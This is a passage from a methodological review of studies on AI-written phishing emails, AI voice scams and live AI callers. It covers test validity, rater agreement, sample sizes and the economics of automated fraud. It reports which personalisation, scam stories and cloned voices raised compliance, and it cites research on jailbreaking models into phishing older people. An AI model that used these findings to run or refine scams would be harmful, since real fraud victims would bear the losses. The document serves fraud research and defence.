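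When a model adapts its messages to each participant's replies, researchers have to do most checks after the conversations end. Two people can independently read a random sample of transcripts and record what the model asked for and whether it stayed within its instructions. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if 100 transcripts contain no faults, the true share of faulty conversations could still be as high as 3%. Faulty conversations should stay in the main analysis, because participants' replies may have caused some of the faults.

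Refusals can be common enough to affect the results. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 18,648 dialogues in which one model played a scammer and another a potential victim. About 28% of the Chinese dialogues and 21% of the English ones broke down, mostly because a model's safety rules interrupted them. The rest were classified as ending in success, detection or no resolution. The researchers had already excluded OpenAI's GPT models, which consistently refused in the first turn.

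Suppose two models each persuade 25% of people when they cooperate, but one refuses 4% of the time and the other 40%. Their overall rates will be 24% and 15%. Studies should report both the overall rate, which helps indicate how useful each model would be to a fraudster who didn't try to get around its safeguards, and the rate without refusals, which is closer to a measure of persuasiveness. The rate without refusals can also mislead, because a model that refuses mainly when people seem confused or frightened will be measured on a different group of people from one that never refuses.

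### Model versions and ageing results

Other researchers can repeat a study that used a fixed script by reusing the script. If a model wrote the messages, they need to know the exact model version, the full instructions, the maximum number of turns, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's word choices vary. They also need to know what memory and lookup tools the model had, and when the study took place, because a company may change a model's filters without renaming the model.

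Yuan and colleagues capped each dialogue at ten turns and named their eight models, but some names are more exact than others. "Claude-Sonnet-4.5-Thinking" is fairly specific, whereas "Qwen-Max-Latest" sounds like a label for whichever version was newest at the time. The choice of model made a large difference. Outcomes differed significantly between models in both English and Chinese, and each model's outcomes also differed between the two languages. A study that says only that "an AI" wrote the messages therefore omits an important part of what it tested.

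Saving every transcript helps more with single messages than with dialogues. Researchers can send an old set of emails to new participants years later, but a new participant in a dialogue will give different replies, and the old model may no longer be available to respond to them. Researchers can keep a copy of the model if its weights are downloadable. Of the models in Yuan and colleagues' study, they could do this with Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1.

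Published experiments often cover models that are no longer the best available. Google has released newer models than Gemini 3 Pro, which Akbulut and colleagues tested, and Anthropic has released newer models than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The old results are still valid for the older models, but they aren't reliable estimates for current ones. They aren't necessarily a lower limit either, because a newer model may be more persuasive but also refuse more often.

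People also change as they get used to AI-written messages or hear warnings about them. If a 2025 generator persuaded 20% of participants and a 2026 generator persuaded 24%, the 4-point difference would reflect changes in both the models and the people. Running the old generator again in 2026 would separate the two. If it then persuaded only 15%, the new generator would be 9 points more persuasive among 2026 participants.

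## How can such a test be shown to be valid and reliable?

Researchers often call a questionnaire or a phishing quiz "validated". Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain that this means only that somebody has collected evidence about the test. The label doesn't show whether the evidence was favourable, or which people and purposes it applies to.

They give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but which doctors no longer widely recommend for screening. Many men with high readings have no cancer, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help. The test is still useful for monitoring men after treatment. A phishing test can likewise suit one purpose and not another.

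### Validity as an argument

The main reference on test validity and reliability is the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, which three American professional organisations publish jointly. In June 2024 they named a committee to revise the 2014 edition, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). Under the Standards, researchers validate a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. The evidence can come from the test's content, how people arrive at their responses, the relations between items, the relations between scores and other measures, and the consequences of testing.

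The psychologist Michael Kane developed a way to decide which evidence matters most. Researchers write down every assumption between what a participant did and the conclusion they want to draw, then test the most doubtful ones. For a staged phone scam, the reasoning has four steps. A rater listens to a call and records that the participant complied (scoring). Researchers treat the combined results as typical of similar calls (generalisation). They assume real fraud would produce similar results (extrapolation). A bank then uses the results to choose whom to warn (decision). Strong evidence for one step cannot make up for a failure at another.

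More ambitious claims need more support, as Kane argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. The claim that a generator persuaded 12% of 500 participants needs little more than sound scoring. The claim that AI has made older people more likely to lose money depends on several further assumptions.

### Do the scenarios represent real fraud?

In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) describe how they based a ten-item test on real fraud, to evaluate a mobile game that teaches people in India to recognise manipulation. They identified the most common scams in national complaint data, collected 31 victims' stories from news reports and social media, and wrote more than 40 storylines, each in a fraudulent and an honest version. Experts reduced the resulting 80-plus items to 23, and the researchers used the answers of 360 people to pick the final ten.

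Di Nocera and colleagues selected their 106 emails from a pool of 1,016, balancing them by topic, length and warning signs. The phishing emails came from public archives of real campaigns and from the researchers' own inboxes.

Both methods favour fraud that somebody recognised. People add emails to a phishing archive after spotting them, and victims who never notice a fraud don't file complaints. The most convincing scams may therefore be missing from the test.

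An AI-written message may have a realistic scenario but unrealistic text. For example, a model might write a fake debt collector who is polite and offers to call back next week. To check for this, researchers can mix generated messages with real fraudulent ones and ask fraud investigators to rate how typical each one is, without telling them which are which.

### Does the response reflect susceptibility?

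People comply or refuse for many reasons, such as trouble with a screen reader or having no account at the bank a message imitates. Interviews after the test, eye tracking and records of who opened the message help establish why people responded as they did.

Gavett and colleagues had to use reported suspicion as the outcome instead, because so few people declined to log in to their fake websites. That changed what the study measured, since most of the suspicious people had logged in anyway.

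People can also respond differently when they know they are in a study. Formisano and colleagues tried to limit this by making their test look like a popular email program and letting participants use their own computer or phone. But participants still knew that their task was to find fraudulent emails. Zhuo and colleagues point out that such knowledge can make people either more cautious or more careless. A researcher therefore can't correct for it simply by adding or subtracting a few points.

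Researchers can measure the effect of expecting deception by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants that some messages may be deceptive, then comparing their compliance with that of the other half. They can also ask everyone, before revealing the study's purpose, whether they suspected a test.

Excluding participants who say they suspected a test is risky. Suppose 40 of 200 people comply, and 60 of those who refused say they suspected a test. Excluding those 60 raises the compliance rate from 20% to 29%. But some of them may have recognised the scam and only later concluded that it was part of the study. A more convincing generator would also arouse less suspicion, so fewer people would be excluded from its group than from the others. It is better to report results for everyone, and to exclude the suspicious participants only in a secondary analysis.

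### Paid participants and real targets

Online panels, whose members are paid to complete studies, supply participants quickly. But panel members differ from the targets of real fraud in ways that could bias the results in either direction.

A panel member who has to install an app or enter a code may assume it is part of the job. Members are also more likely to comply because they trust the platform, want to be paid and usually risk none of their own savings. But experienced members have probably encountered deception in earlier studies and may be watching for it.

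Fraudsters also don't need to persuade the average person, because they can contact huge numbers of people and concentrate on the few who reply. Those few may include people too isolated, ill or unfamiliar with computers to join a panel. A generator that is slightly more persuasive to panel members might be no more persuasive to these people.

Researchers can weight a sample to match the population's age and education, but that doesn't correct for differences in trust or in what people stand to lose. They can check more directly by repeating one scenario with people recruited by post or through a community organisation. If the two samples respond alike, the panel's other results become more credible.

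### Does the score predict behaviour outside the test?

The best evidence for this would come from testing people and then recording what happens to them later. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues call for such studies and suggest also using public records, because victims under-report fraud. Their own evidence is the correlation of −0.21 between people's sorting scores and their responses to fake phishing emails in their inboxes.

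Random error weakens this correlation, and researchers can correct for it with a formula:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test × reliability of outcome)

Assume a reliability of 0.8 for the sorting test and 0.6 for the inbox score. The calculation is then

−0.21 ÷ √(0.8 × 0.6) = −0.21 ÷ 0.69 = −0.30

The measures would share about 9% of their variance instead of 4%. The reliability of 0.8 is plausible, since Kleitman and colleagues found an alpha of 0.80 for the phishing emails and 0.81 for the genuine ones in a similar test. The inbox reliability of 0.6 is a guess. If it were 0.3, the corrected correlation would be −0.43. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the correction also widens the confidence interval from (−0.34, −0.07) to about (−0.49, −0.10), even if those reliabilities are exactly right.

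The corrected correlation estimates how closely the two underlying tendencies are related. The correction doesn't make the test better at identifying vulnerable people, because a clinic would have only the ordinary scores, which contain measurement error. Researchers should therefore report both the corrected and uncorrected correlations, along with the reliabilities they used. The correction also doesn't remove the influence of age.

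### Does the result carry over to other groups, languages and years?

Two groups can have different average scores even if they are equally susceptible. Measurement invariance means that a test works the same way in each group, so that people with the same susceptibility can expect the same score. *Relational needs satisfaction scale*, which adapts a psychological questionnaire to Bosnian, describes four increasingly strict checks. Applied to a questionnaire about fraud, they could fail like this:

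| Check | What must be the same in each group | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements reflect the trait | Listening to telemarketers is a sign of susceptibility in one country but not in another |
| Metric | How strongly each statement reflects it | Answering unknown calls says more about pensioners than about people who take calls for work |
| Scalar | The average answer of people with the same level of the trait | One group answers every call for family reasons, so it scores higher without being more susceptible |
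| Strict | The random variation in answers | A confusing translation makes one group's answers more erratic |

Comparing groups' average scores requires at least the scalar check. In Han and colleagues' comparison of Black and white older adults, one statement about answering the phone accounted for nearly all of the gap. If that statement fails the scalar check, the gap may have nothing to do with susceptibility.

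Small changes to a test also raise the question of whether it is still valid and reliable. *When awareness is not enough* reports that rewording some items for students left the structure and core meaning of the scale unchanged. Researchers could check this by comparing students' answers with those of other adults.

Staged scams need a similar check. Suppose younger and older people respond alike to five scripts, but 30% of the younger group and 10% of the older group comply with a sixth about a parcel. Compliance with that script probably depends on how often people order online as well as how susceptible they are. In another language, a generator may write less fluently or refuse more often, so a lower compliance rate wouldn't show that its speakers are more careful. Results also go out of date, and repeating the test with an old script or generator helps to show by how much.

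### Do raters agree?

When participants type a password, a computer can record it. When they talk, someone has to decide whether they complied. Suppose two raters independently read 200 transcripts:

| | Rater 2: complied | Rater 2: did not comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: complied** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Rater 1: did not comply** | 10 | 160 | 170 |
| **Total** | 30 | 170 | 200 |

They agree on 180 transcripts, or 90%. But two people who rarely choose "complied" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

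κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

As *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* explains, chance agreement comes from the row and column totals. Each rater chose "complied" 15% of the time, so they would both choose it by chance in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of cases. They would both choose "did not comply" in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%. Together, that makes 74.5%, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

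Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. McHugh, in a guide for medical researchers, considers anything below 0.60 inadequate, although Cohen called values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate. The result here is barely above McHugh's threshold, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.77.

Percentage agreement is especially misleading when compliance is rare. If each rater found only 12 cases of compliance and they agreed on 4 of them, overall agreement would rise to 92% but kappa would fall to 0.29. The raters would disagree about 16 of the 20 conversations that at least one of them counted as compliance. McHugh cites a real example from laboratory medicine, where visual and automated inspection of samples agreed 94.2% of the time but kappa was only 0.555. The guide recommends calculating both percentage agreement and kappa.

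Low agreement between raters often means the scoring rule is vague. For example, "showed no scepticism" leaves more to judgment than "gave at least one digit". A language model can also rate transcripts, but researchers still have to compare its ratings with people's, because a model can be perfectly consistent while making the same mistake every time.

### Would another message give the same result?

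One message says little about an individual. If people's results on any two messages correlate at r, the reliability of a score based on k messages is

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

In Kleitman and colleagues' test, the average correlation between phishing emails was about 0.17. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.17 for one email, 0.51 for five and 0.80 for twenty. Comparing two generators doesn't require scores this reliable, because individual differences average out over many people. That comparison depends on how much a generator's variants differ in persuasiveness.

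Researchers who test people before and after training also need two versions of the test. To stop people from remembering the answers, Roy and colleagues changed each item's appearance but kept its storyline. If the second version is slightly easier, the higher scores would look like an effect of training. Giving half the participants each version first solves this problem, but participants may still remember the storylines.

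### Testing the same people twice

Psychologists usually check whether a test gives stable results by repeating it after a few weeks. When the test involves deception, taking it once can change the result the next time. In Zhuo and colleagues' model of phishing, people who find out they were deceived update their knowledge and attitudes, while people who never find out carry on as before.

Sometimes the change is towards less caution. The university employees in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* saw a teaching page whenever they clicked a fake phishing link. After adjusting for differences between employees, the researchers estimate that a click raised the chance of clicking in the next campaign by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The effect was larger when the two emails used similar cues. People may have become bolder because clicking had no bad consequences. Teaching pages that appealed to emotion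 or explained how to report an email largely removed the effect.

The researchers conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people. This conclusion fits their lower estimate better than their upper one, which would account for about two-thirds of the raw 11-point gap between employees who had clicked the previous email and those who had not.

Those figures imply a correlation of only about 0.11 between clicking in one campaign and clicking in the next. Reporting was much more consistent. Of the employees who reported one email, 43% reported the next, compared with 4% of those who didn't report the first. These rates imply a correlation of nearly 0.4. Whether someone reports an email may therefore be a better sign of their habits than whether they click.

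Researchers can measure how much the first test affects the second by randomly varying the order of two scenarios. If 20% of people comply with a fake parcel notice when it comes first and 14% when it comes after a fake bank warning, the earlier test has lowered compliance by 6 percentage points. Researchers can also send many messages before revealing that they are tests, as Pehlivanoglu and colleagues did, and compare each person's responses on odd and even days. This shows how consistent people are within a month, but not whether they would respond the same way a year later.

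### Comparing AI and human persuaders fairly

The AI and the human persuader need the same scenario and must ask for the same thing. If the AI asks for a click and the human asks for a password, more people will probably comply with the AI even if it is less persuasive. Both also need the same information about the target, the same channel and the same limit on the number of messages.

The human writers compared with the AI should be skilled and motivated. Students writing one email for course credit are poor substitutes for professional fraudsters. Researchers can't reasonably hire criminals, but they can recruit security testers or experienced salespeople and pay them for each success. They need several writers, because one who is exceptionally good or bad could determine the result.

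Giving humans and models equal time makes it possible to compare their persuasiveness, but a fraudster also cares about the time and money each success takes. If a human needs 30 minutes to write a message that persuades 6% of people and a model needs one minute to write one that persuades 4%, the human is more persuasive per message. But in the same working time, with each message sent to a different person, the model would produce 20 times as many successes. Studies should report the time and money each side used, so that readers can compare both persuasiveness per message and successes for a given amount of time or money.

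Researchers have to assign participants to the AI or the human at random. If the human works only during office hours and the model answers all night, the two may reach different people. Neither the participants nor the people who rate the conversations should know whether the AI or the human is replying. Instant replies can reveal a model, so researchers may need to delay them. They can check how well the blinding worked by asking participants afterwards which they thought they were dealing with.

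A control group that receives a bare request shows how many people would comply without any persuasion. Suppose 18% of that group comply, compared with 20% for the human and 22% for the AI. Most of the people who complied with the human or the AI would then have done so without being persuaded. A second control, an honest message from a real organisation, shows whether people are responding to the deception or simply click on most things.

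The sample also has to be large enough. A study needs about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 20% to 40%, and about 1,140 per group for a rise from 2% to 4%. In Zhuo and colleagues' review, about 30% of the simulated phishing experiments had fewer than 70 people per group.

A small study also can't show that AI persuades as well as a human. With 100 people per group and 20% compliance in both, the confidence interval for the difference runs from 11 points in the AI's favour to 11 points in the human's. Researchers who want to claim equality should decide in advance how small a difference they would count as equal. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take almost 1,400 people per group, and more if the scripts vary much.

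### Checks for reading a study

| Question | Good evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scenarios resemble real fraud? | Researchers sampled them from known cases, and experts rated the texts blind | Researchers chose the examples themselves |
| Does the response mean compliance? | A recorded action, plus interviews | "Unsure" or a polite reply counts as success |
| Did people know it was a test? | Researchers asked before revealing the purpose | Suspicious participants are missing from the main result |
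| Does the score predict anything? | Later behaviour outside the test | Only a correlation with another questionnaire |
| Can the groups be compared? | Scalar invariance | One statement explains the whole gap |
| Do raters agree? | Kappa with a confidence interval, plus percentage agreement | Percentage agreement alone |
| Is the score stable? | Many messages, in random order | One message per person |
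| Is the AI–human comparison fair? | Same request, skilled humans, random assignment, blinding and a control | "No significant difference" in a small sample |

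## Do AI-written emails and AI voices deceive people as well as human ones?

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) compared phishing emails written by an AI system with one written by human experts. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The control group got a generic message adapted from spam, and the second group got the experts' email. For the third group, an automated tool searched the web for information about each person's work and interests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote an email from what it found. The fourth group's emails were produced the same way, but the researchers could correct them before sending. The researchers measured whether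 each person clicked the link in the email.

| Email | Clicked | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

These counts come from the paper's exact percentages. One passage swaps the sizes of the two AI groups, but the figure for AI alone, 53.8%, matches 14 people out of 26, and no whole number out of 25 gives that percentage.

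Heiding and colleagues tested about 25 people per group, too few to support their conclusion that the AI performed on par with the experts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two runs from 28 percentage points in the experts' favour to 27 in the AI's.

A formatting mistake adds to the uncertainty. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link covered about 25 more words than intended. Eight of the 11 people who received those emails clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who received the email as planned. The difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.12), but if the mistake did attract clicks, perhaps accidental ones, the experts' real click rate was closer to 38% than to 54%. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), has the same click rates but adds confidence intervals and mentions the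 mistake in the main results.

### Authorship or personalisation?

Even a much larger version of this experiment couldn't show whether AI or people write better phishing emails, because the emails also differed in how personalized they were. The experts wrote one message that would suit most students and sent it to their whole group, while the AI wrote a new message for each person and could mention recent projects or collaborators. With that extra information, the AI might get the same click rate as the experts even if it wrote less well.

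The control email also made a less attractive offer. It advertised a workshop that cost several hundred dollars, while the experts' email offered a chance to work as a research assistant. The published control email gives a starting date in February 2024, and the experts' email has a deadline in November 2024. If the researchers sent both at about the same time, the workshop had ended months earlier. Some of the 42-point gap between the control and the fully automated emails may therefore come from the offer and its timing rather than from tailoring or writing.

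When the researchers asked people about their reasons, people said in about 40% of responses from the AI groups that personalisation had increased their trust, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. This is some evidence that personalisation helped, but people don't always know why they clicked, and those who had clicked answered straight away, while the others answered about a week later.

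The click rates themselves are hard to apply elsewhere. Participants had told the researchers their university and field of work, which helped the tool find the right person, and they had reason to expect emails that suited their interests. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 claimed their gift card within a week or clicked, and some of the other 41 may never have seen the email. Dividing the 44 clicks by 60 gives 73%, which overcorrects for unseen emails because everyone who clicked is automatically among the 60.

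*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), a similar comparison by some of the same researchers a year earlier, reported click rates of 30–44% for emails by OpenAI's GPT-4, 69–79% for emails that people wrote using a set of rules for effective phishing, and 19–28% for a control group. Heiding and colleagues took the 2024 results as a sign that AI had caught up, and projected, from a straight line through the two years' results, that it would soon overtake experts. But between the studies, the human rate fell by 15 to 25 points, while the AI rate rose by 10 to 24. The emails and participants also changed, so much of the catching up may reflect a weaker human email in 2024.

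### A field trial with 7,700 people

A newer trial comes much closer to separating authorship from personalisation. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, used people's email addresses to search the web for information about them, and had a language model write each person an email based on the results. They presented the findings in August 2026 and report that this almost tripled the click rate compared with generic phishing. Phishing Tackle, a company that sells phishing training, gives the rates for all four groups:

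| | Generic email | Personalised email |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 4.1% | 24.2% (100 recipients) |
| Written by AI | 3.7% | 10.0% |

Generic emails worked about equally well whether AI or people wrote them. Personalisation multiplied the success rate of AI emails by 2.7 and that of human-written emails by almost 6. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that took part in the trial, gives a factor of 2.4, comparing personalised AI emails with generic human ones.

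With only 100 recipients, the rate for the hand-written personalised emails could plausibly be between 17% and 34%, but even 17% is well above 10%. Unless those 100 people were unusually easy to deceive, human writers who tailored each message were considerably more persuasive than the automated system. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 experiment, where the experts didn't tailor their email to individuals. The trial tested only one automated system, and a newer model or a better search might narrow the gap.

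The automated emails' click rate was less than a fifth of the rate Heiding and colleagues found. Differences between the participants probably explain more of this gap than the AI does, because Heiding's university volunteers had supplied information about themselves and expected tailored messages.

According to Phishing Tackle, each automated email cost roughly three US cents, so at a 10% click rate, each click cost about 30 cents. Heiding and colleagues spent about 34 minutes per email when they researched and wrote emails by hand for four people. If the hand-written emails in the larger trial took as long, each click required about 2 hours and 20 minutes of work.

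### Employees and email ratings

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested about 9,000 employees of a university with phishing emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation. The AI-written emails were as effective as the human-written ones, and in some cases more so. The researchers also sent a questionnaire to people who had entered data. The sample was far larger than in Heiding and colleagues' experiment, but all from one institution. *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) tested employees of three organisations with traditional phishing emails, emails with QR codes and emails written by a language model. Testing several workforces helps to show whether a difference between kinds of email holds across employers.

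Instead of testing people covertly, other researchers ask them to judge emails. For *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a language model wrote all the emails, using increasing amounts of information about the recipient's workplace. Participants said they would open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 ratings. The most personalised emails scored 7.6 points higher for convincingness, and authorship can't explain the increase because AI wrote every email. The 36.9% measures what people said they would do, so it isn't comparable with the 10.0% who clicked in Czybik and colleagues' trial.

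*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares people's ratings of AI-written phishing emails with ratings of real ones. One group saw three AI-written phishing emails, the other saw three real ones, and both also saw two harmless emails. The real phishing emails came from a set of 35 in the database of the APWG, an international anti-phishing group. They are a more realistic human baseline than an email written by a researcher, although the database, like other phishing archives, probably lacks the most convincing human-written emails.

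### Older volunteers

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, and each received one to three. Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the participants (95% confidence interval 6.5% to 18.4%) or 4.5% of the 268 emails. The paper calls them "compromised", though they had only opened a web page that told them about the study.

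The study included no human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI deceives older adults better or worse than a human would. It also doesn't show that older adults are more careful than the university volunteers, 54% of whom clicked on the fully automated emails. The older volunteers received templates rather than messages about their own work, and they got several within a few days, which Heiding and Lermen note may have made them more cautious.

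The results by model are too uncertain to rank the models:

| Emails written by a model from | Clicks | Emails | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8 | 91 | 8.8% |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 1 | 22 | 4.5% |
| xAI (Grok) | 3 | 83 | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| OpenAI (GPT) | 0 | 33 | 0% |

The email counts in this table add up to 269, one more than the stated total. A model with a true click rate of 5% would get no clicks from 40 emails about 13% of the time. The emails also used different templates, so one especially attractive template could explain Meta's lead.

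One participant's account is relevant to whether such clicks reflect susceptibility to real fraud. An 85-year-old retired physician who had clicked told the researchers about recently almost losing money in a real phishing scam, before the bank declined the transaction.

### AI voices in recorded scams

The voice experiment with the overall compliance rate of 16.5% comes from *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (2026), also by Fred Heiding, with Mayrink Verdun and other colleagues. The experiment divided 4,100 US adults among 37 conditions, covering five scam stories, six AI voice systems and human voices for comparison. Each participant heard one recording or read one transcript, then rated the caller and said whether they would comply. Four of the paper's eight authors work at Meta, which developed one of the six systems.

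The highest compliance rate was 36.1%, for a call in which a cloned voice played a sister in distress. This doesn't mean 36% of people would send money to such a caller, because the researchers counted "unsure" as compliance. If half of the 36.1% were unsure, only 18% said yes. A live call could also change the rate in either direction, since the caller could pressure people, but they could hang up and phone their sister. The voice presumably wasn't that of the participant's own sister, in which case the experiment didn't test the main danger of voice cloning, which is that people recognise someone they love.

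With about 111 people per condition, the 36.1% figure has a margin of error of about 9 points. The highest of 37 results is also more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, because a condition is more likely to come first if chance has raised its result.

The comparison with human voices has similar limits. A human voice got 32.6% compliance with a donation request and 24.1% with a story about a grandmother and the police. The best AI result was only slightly higher than one of the human ones, and it came from a different story. Even if the story were the same, the difference between two groups of 111 people, each with 16.5% compliance, would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The researchers describe some AI voices as comparable to human ones, or even slightly better, based mainly on how participants rated them.

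The story mattered. The odds of compliance were about 3 times as high for the donation call as for a call about a credit card, and 5.3 times as high for the call from the sister in distress. If the 5.3 figure wasn't adjusted for other factors, it implies a compliance rate of about 10% for the credit card call. The donation and credit card calls used the same five AI voices, so the voices can't explain the difference between them. The sister's call used a cloned voice, so its high rate may come from the story, the cloning or both.

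Of the ratings given to the caller, persuasiveness predicted compliance most strongly, whether or not participants thought the voice was human. But the same people rated the caller and said whether they would comply. Those inclined to comply for another reason, such as worry about their own family, may have rated the caller as more persuasive as a result.

### Can people hear that a voice is artificial?

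In the same experiment, participants identified 70.3% of the AI voices as AI. That sounds like a fair ability to recognise them, but they correctly identified human voices only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time. If everyone who didn't call a human voice human called it AI, the false-alarm rate was between 54.2% and 75.7%. Subtracting the z-value of the false-alarm rate from that of the hit rate gives d′:

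Fewest human voices recognised: 0.533 − 0.697 = −0.16

Most human voices recognised: 0.533 − 0.105 = 0.43

Even with a d′ of 0.43, an unbiased listener would answer correctly only about 58% of the time. Participants mostly tended strongly to say "AI", perhaps because the survey had made them think about it. If some gave no clear answer about the human voices, the true false-alarm rate was lower and d′ somewhat higher.

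Experience with AI didn't seem to help. People who had never used AI identified 54.4% of AI callers, and those who used it often or very often identified 51.2%. These figures leave out how often each group mistook human callers for AI, so the groups could still differ in skill if one was more inclined to label any caller as AI.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* also found a d′ of about zero when 22 people each listened to 16 short clips. Two men and two synthetic voices read the same four scripts, once calmly and once urgently, so the wording couldn't give the AI away. Participants classified 37.5% of the clips correctly. The researchers describe this as reliably worse than guessing, but they counted "unsure" answers as wrong. A listener who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed the rest would average 37.5%.

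These participants leaned slightly towards calling voices human, the opposite of the bias in the larger study. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. Participants took pauses and filler words such as "um" as signs of a real person, but the scripts for both kinds of voice included them. They also tended to distrust voices that sounded too smooth or too flat, including some of the human ones. The study used only two human speakers, and livelier ones might have changed the results considerably.

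People can also notice that a voice is artificial and still go along with what it asks. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), participants joined a live interview in which one interviewer spoke with a synthetic voice. None of them showed suspicion or hesitation during the conversation. Afterwards, one called it "very obviously a fake voice" but had said nothing because of experience with other deception studies, and another had found it weird but trusted the interviewers. The voice was fairly low quality, and the researchers had prepared participants to expect that. Trust in the setting seems to have mattered more than how the voice sounded.

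Voice quality could still matter in other settings. Several of the 12 people Heiding and colleagues interviewed said vocal cues made an AI call more suspicious than the same words in writing, so an imperfect AI voice may be less persuasive than a text message.

### AI callers in live conversations

João Figueiredo and colleagues built ViKing, an automated caller, to test how an AI handles a real conversation. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, they had 240 people play a secretary at an invented company. Each took three calls without knowing that the caller was an AI. Two callers asked for public information, and the third asked for something a secretary should protect: the chief executive's direct number, a password or the secretary's invented social security number.

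The researchers ran the experiment in four rounds of 60 people, with stronger warnings each time. The counts for the two middle rounds follow from the paper's list of failed calls.

| What participants heard beforehand | Gave the information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 | 77% |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 | 58% |
| The same, with examples | 23 of 60 | 38% |
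| Phone fraudsters have already attacked the company | 20 of 60 | 33% |

Overall, 52% gave the information. The share was 61% for the phone number, 50% for the social security number and 44% for the password.

No human made the same calls, so the study can't show whether the AI was as persuasive as a person. It shows that an AI from 2023 or 2024 could hold a telephone conversation well enough to get an answer, and 68% of participants called the interaction realistic. But the participants had nothing of their own to lose, and their role encouraged them to be helpful. The fall from 77% to 33% shows how strongly the instructions affected the result, but it is an uncertain measure of how well warnings work, because the researchers ran the rounds one after another instead of assigning people to them at random.

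Of the 1,099 people who started the study, 781 left without submitting answers, and the final analysis includes 240. The researchers think many of those who left had opened several studies at once to reserve a place. If some left because they didn't want to give a phone number or talk to strangers, the remaining participants may have been less cautious than most people.

Longer calls succeeded less often, and Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that more time gives people more chances to notice the deception. They call the effect slight, but their estimate is per second, and over a minute it amounts to a fall of about 74% in the odds of success. The AI was instructed to end the call once it had the information, so people who complied at once had short calls. This, rather than detection, may explain much of the fall.

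### What would automated calls cost?

ViKing's calls cost between $0.50 and $1.16 per success, depending on how strongly the researchers had warned the participants. Multiplying each cost by its success rate gives about 39 cents per call at both ends of that range. If only 5% of calls succeeded, the same calls would cost nearly $8 per success. Real calls might be cheaper on average, since many people would hang up quickly, but the published figures depend on volunteers who had agreed to take a call and stay on the line.

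It is harder to estimate whether such calls would be profitable. In their voice study, Heiding and colleagues estimate that calls made by a person on US wages would lose $27 an hour. Three of the six AI systems, Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs, would make between $1 and $3 an hour, and the other three would lose money. Developing the system would cost another $16,120, so a single line would have to make calls day and night for 226 to 655 days to recover that cost. Even the three profitable systems could easily lose money if fewer people complied than the survey suggests.

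The comparison with human callers depends mostly on their wages. The earlier email study uses $34.55 an hour for the United States and $2.25 as a world average. If the voice study used the same American wage, a loss of $27 an hour implies that a human caller brings in about $7.50 an hour. At a wage of $2.25, the same caller would produce a profit of about $5 an hour, more than any of the AI systems on a single line. AI's advantage would then come from making many calls at once.

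The email estimates have a similar problem. Heiding and colleagues calculate that, at the world average wage, fully automated emails would earn $98 an hour and the experts' emails $1.20. They assume that each payment is $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, a conversion rate taken from ordinary marketing. An email of either kind would bring in about $1.70 before costs, so nearly all of the difference comes from the human work involved, which takes one minute for an automated email and 30 minutes for an expert one.

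But in the experiment, everyone in the experts' group received the same email. If the 30 minutes covers writing that one email, that is 75 seconds for each of the 24 recipients, and the same calculation gives about $80 an hour instead of $1.20. Automation saves far more when every recipient needs a different message, which is also when Czybik and colleagues found human writers most persuasive in their trial.

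## Does a week of chat with an AI build trust that can be exploited?

In most staged scams, the request comes with the first message or a few minutes later. In a romance-baiting scam, it comes after weeks or months of friendly conversation. The scammer poses as a possible partner or a friend, wins the target's trust, and only then suggests a fake investment. Many people call this pig butchering, a name some researchers avoid because it is dehumanising. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı et al., 2026) analysed the manuals that guide such operations and found that scammers systematically use communication and relationship tactics to gain victims' trust and commitment.

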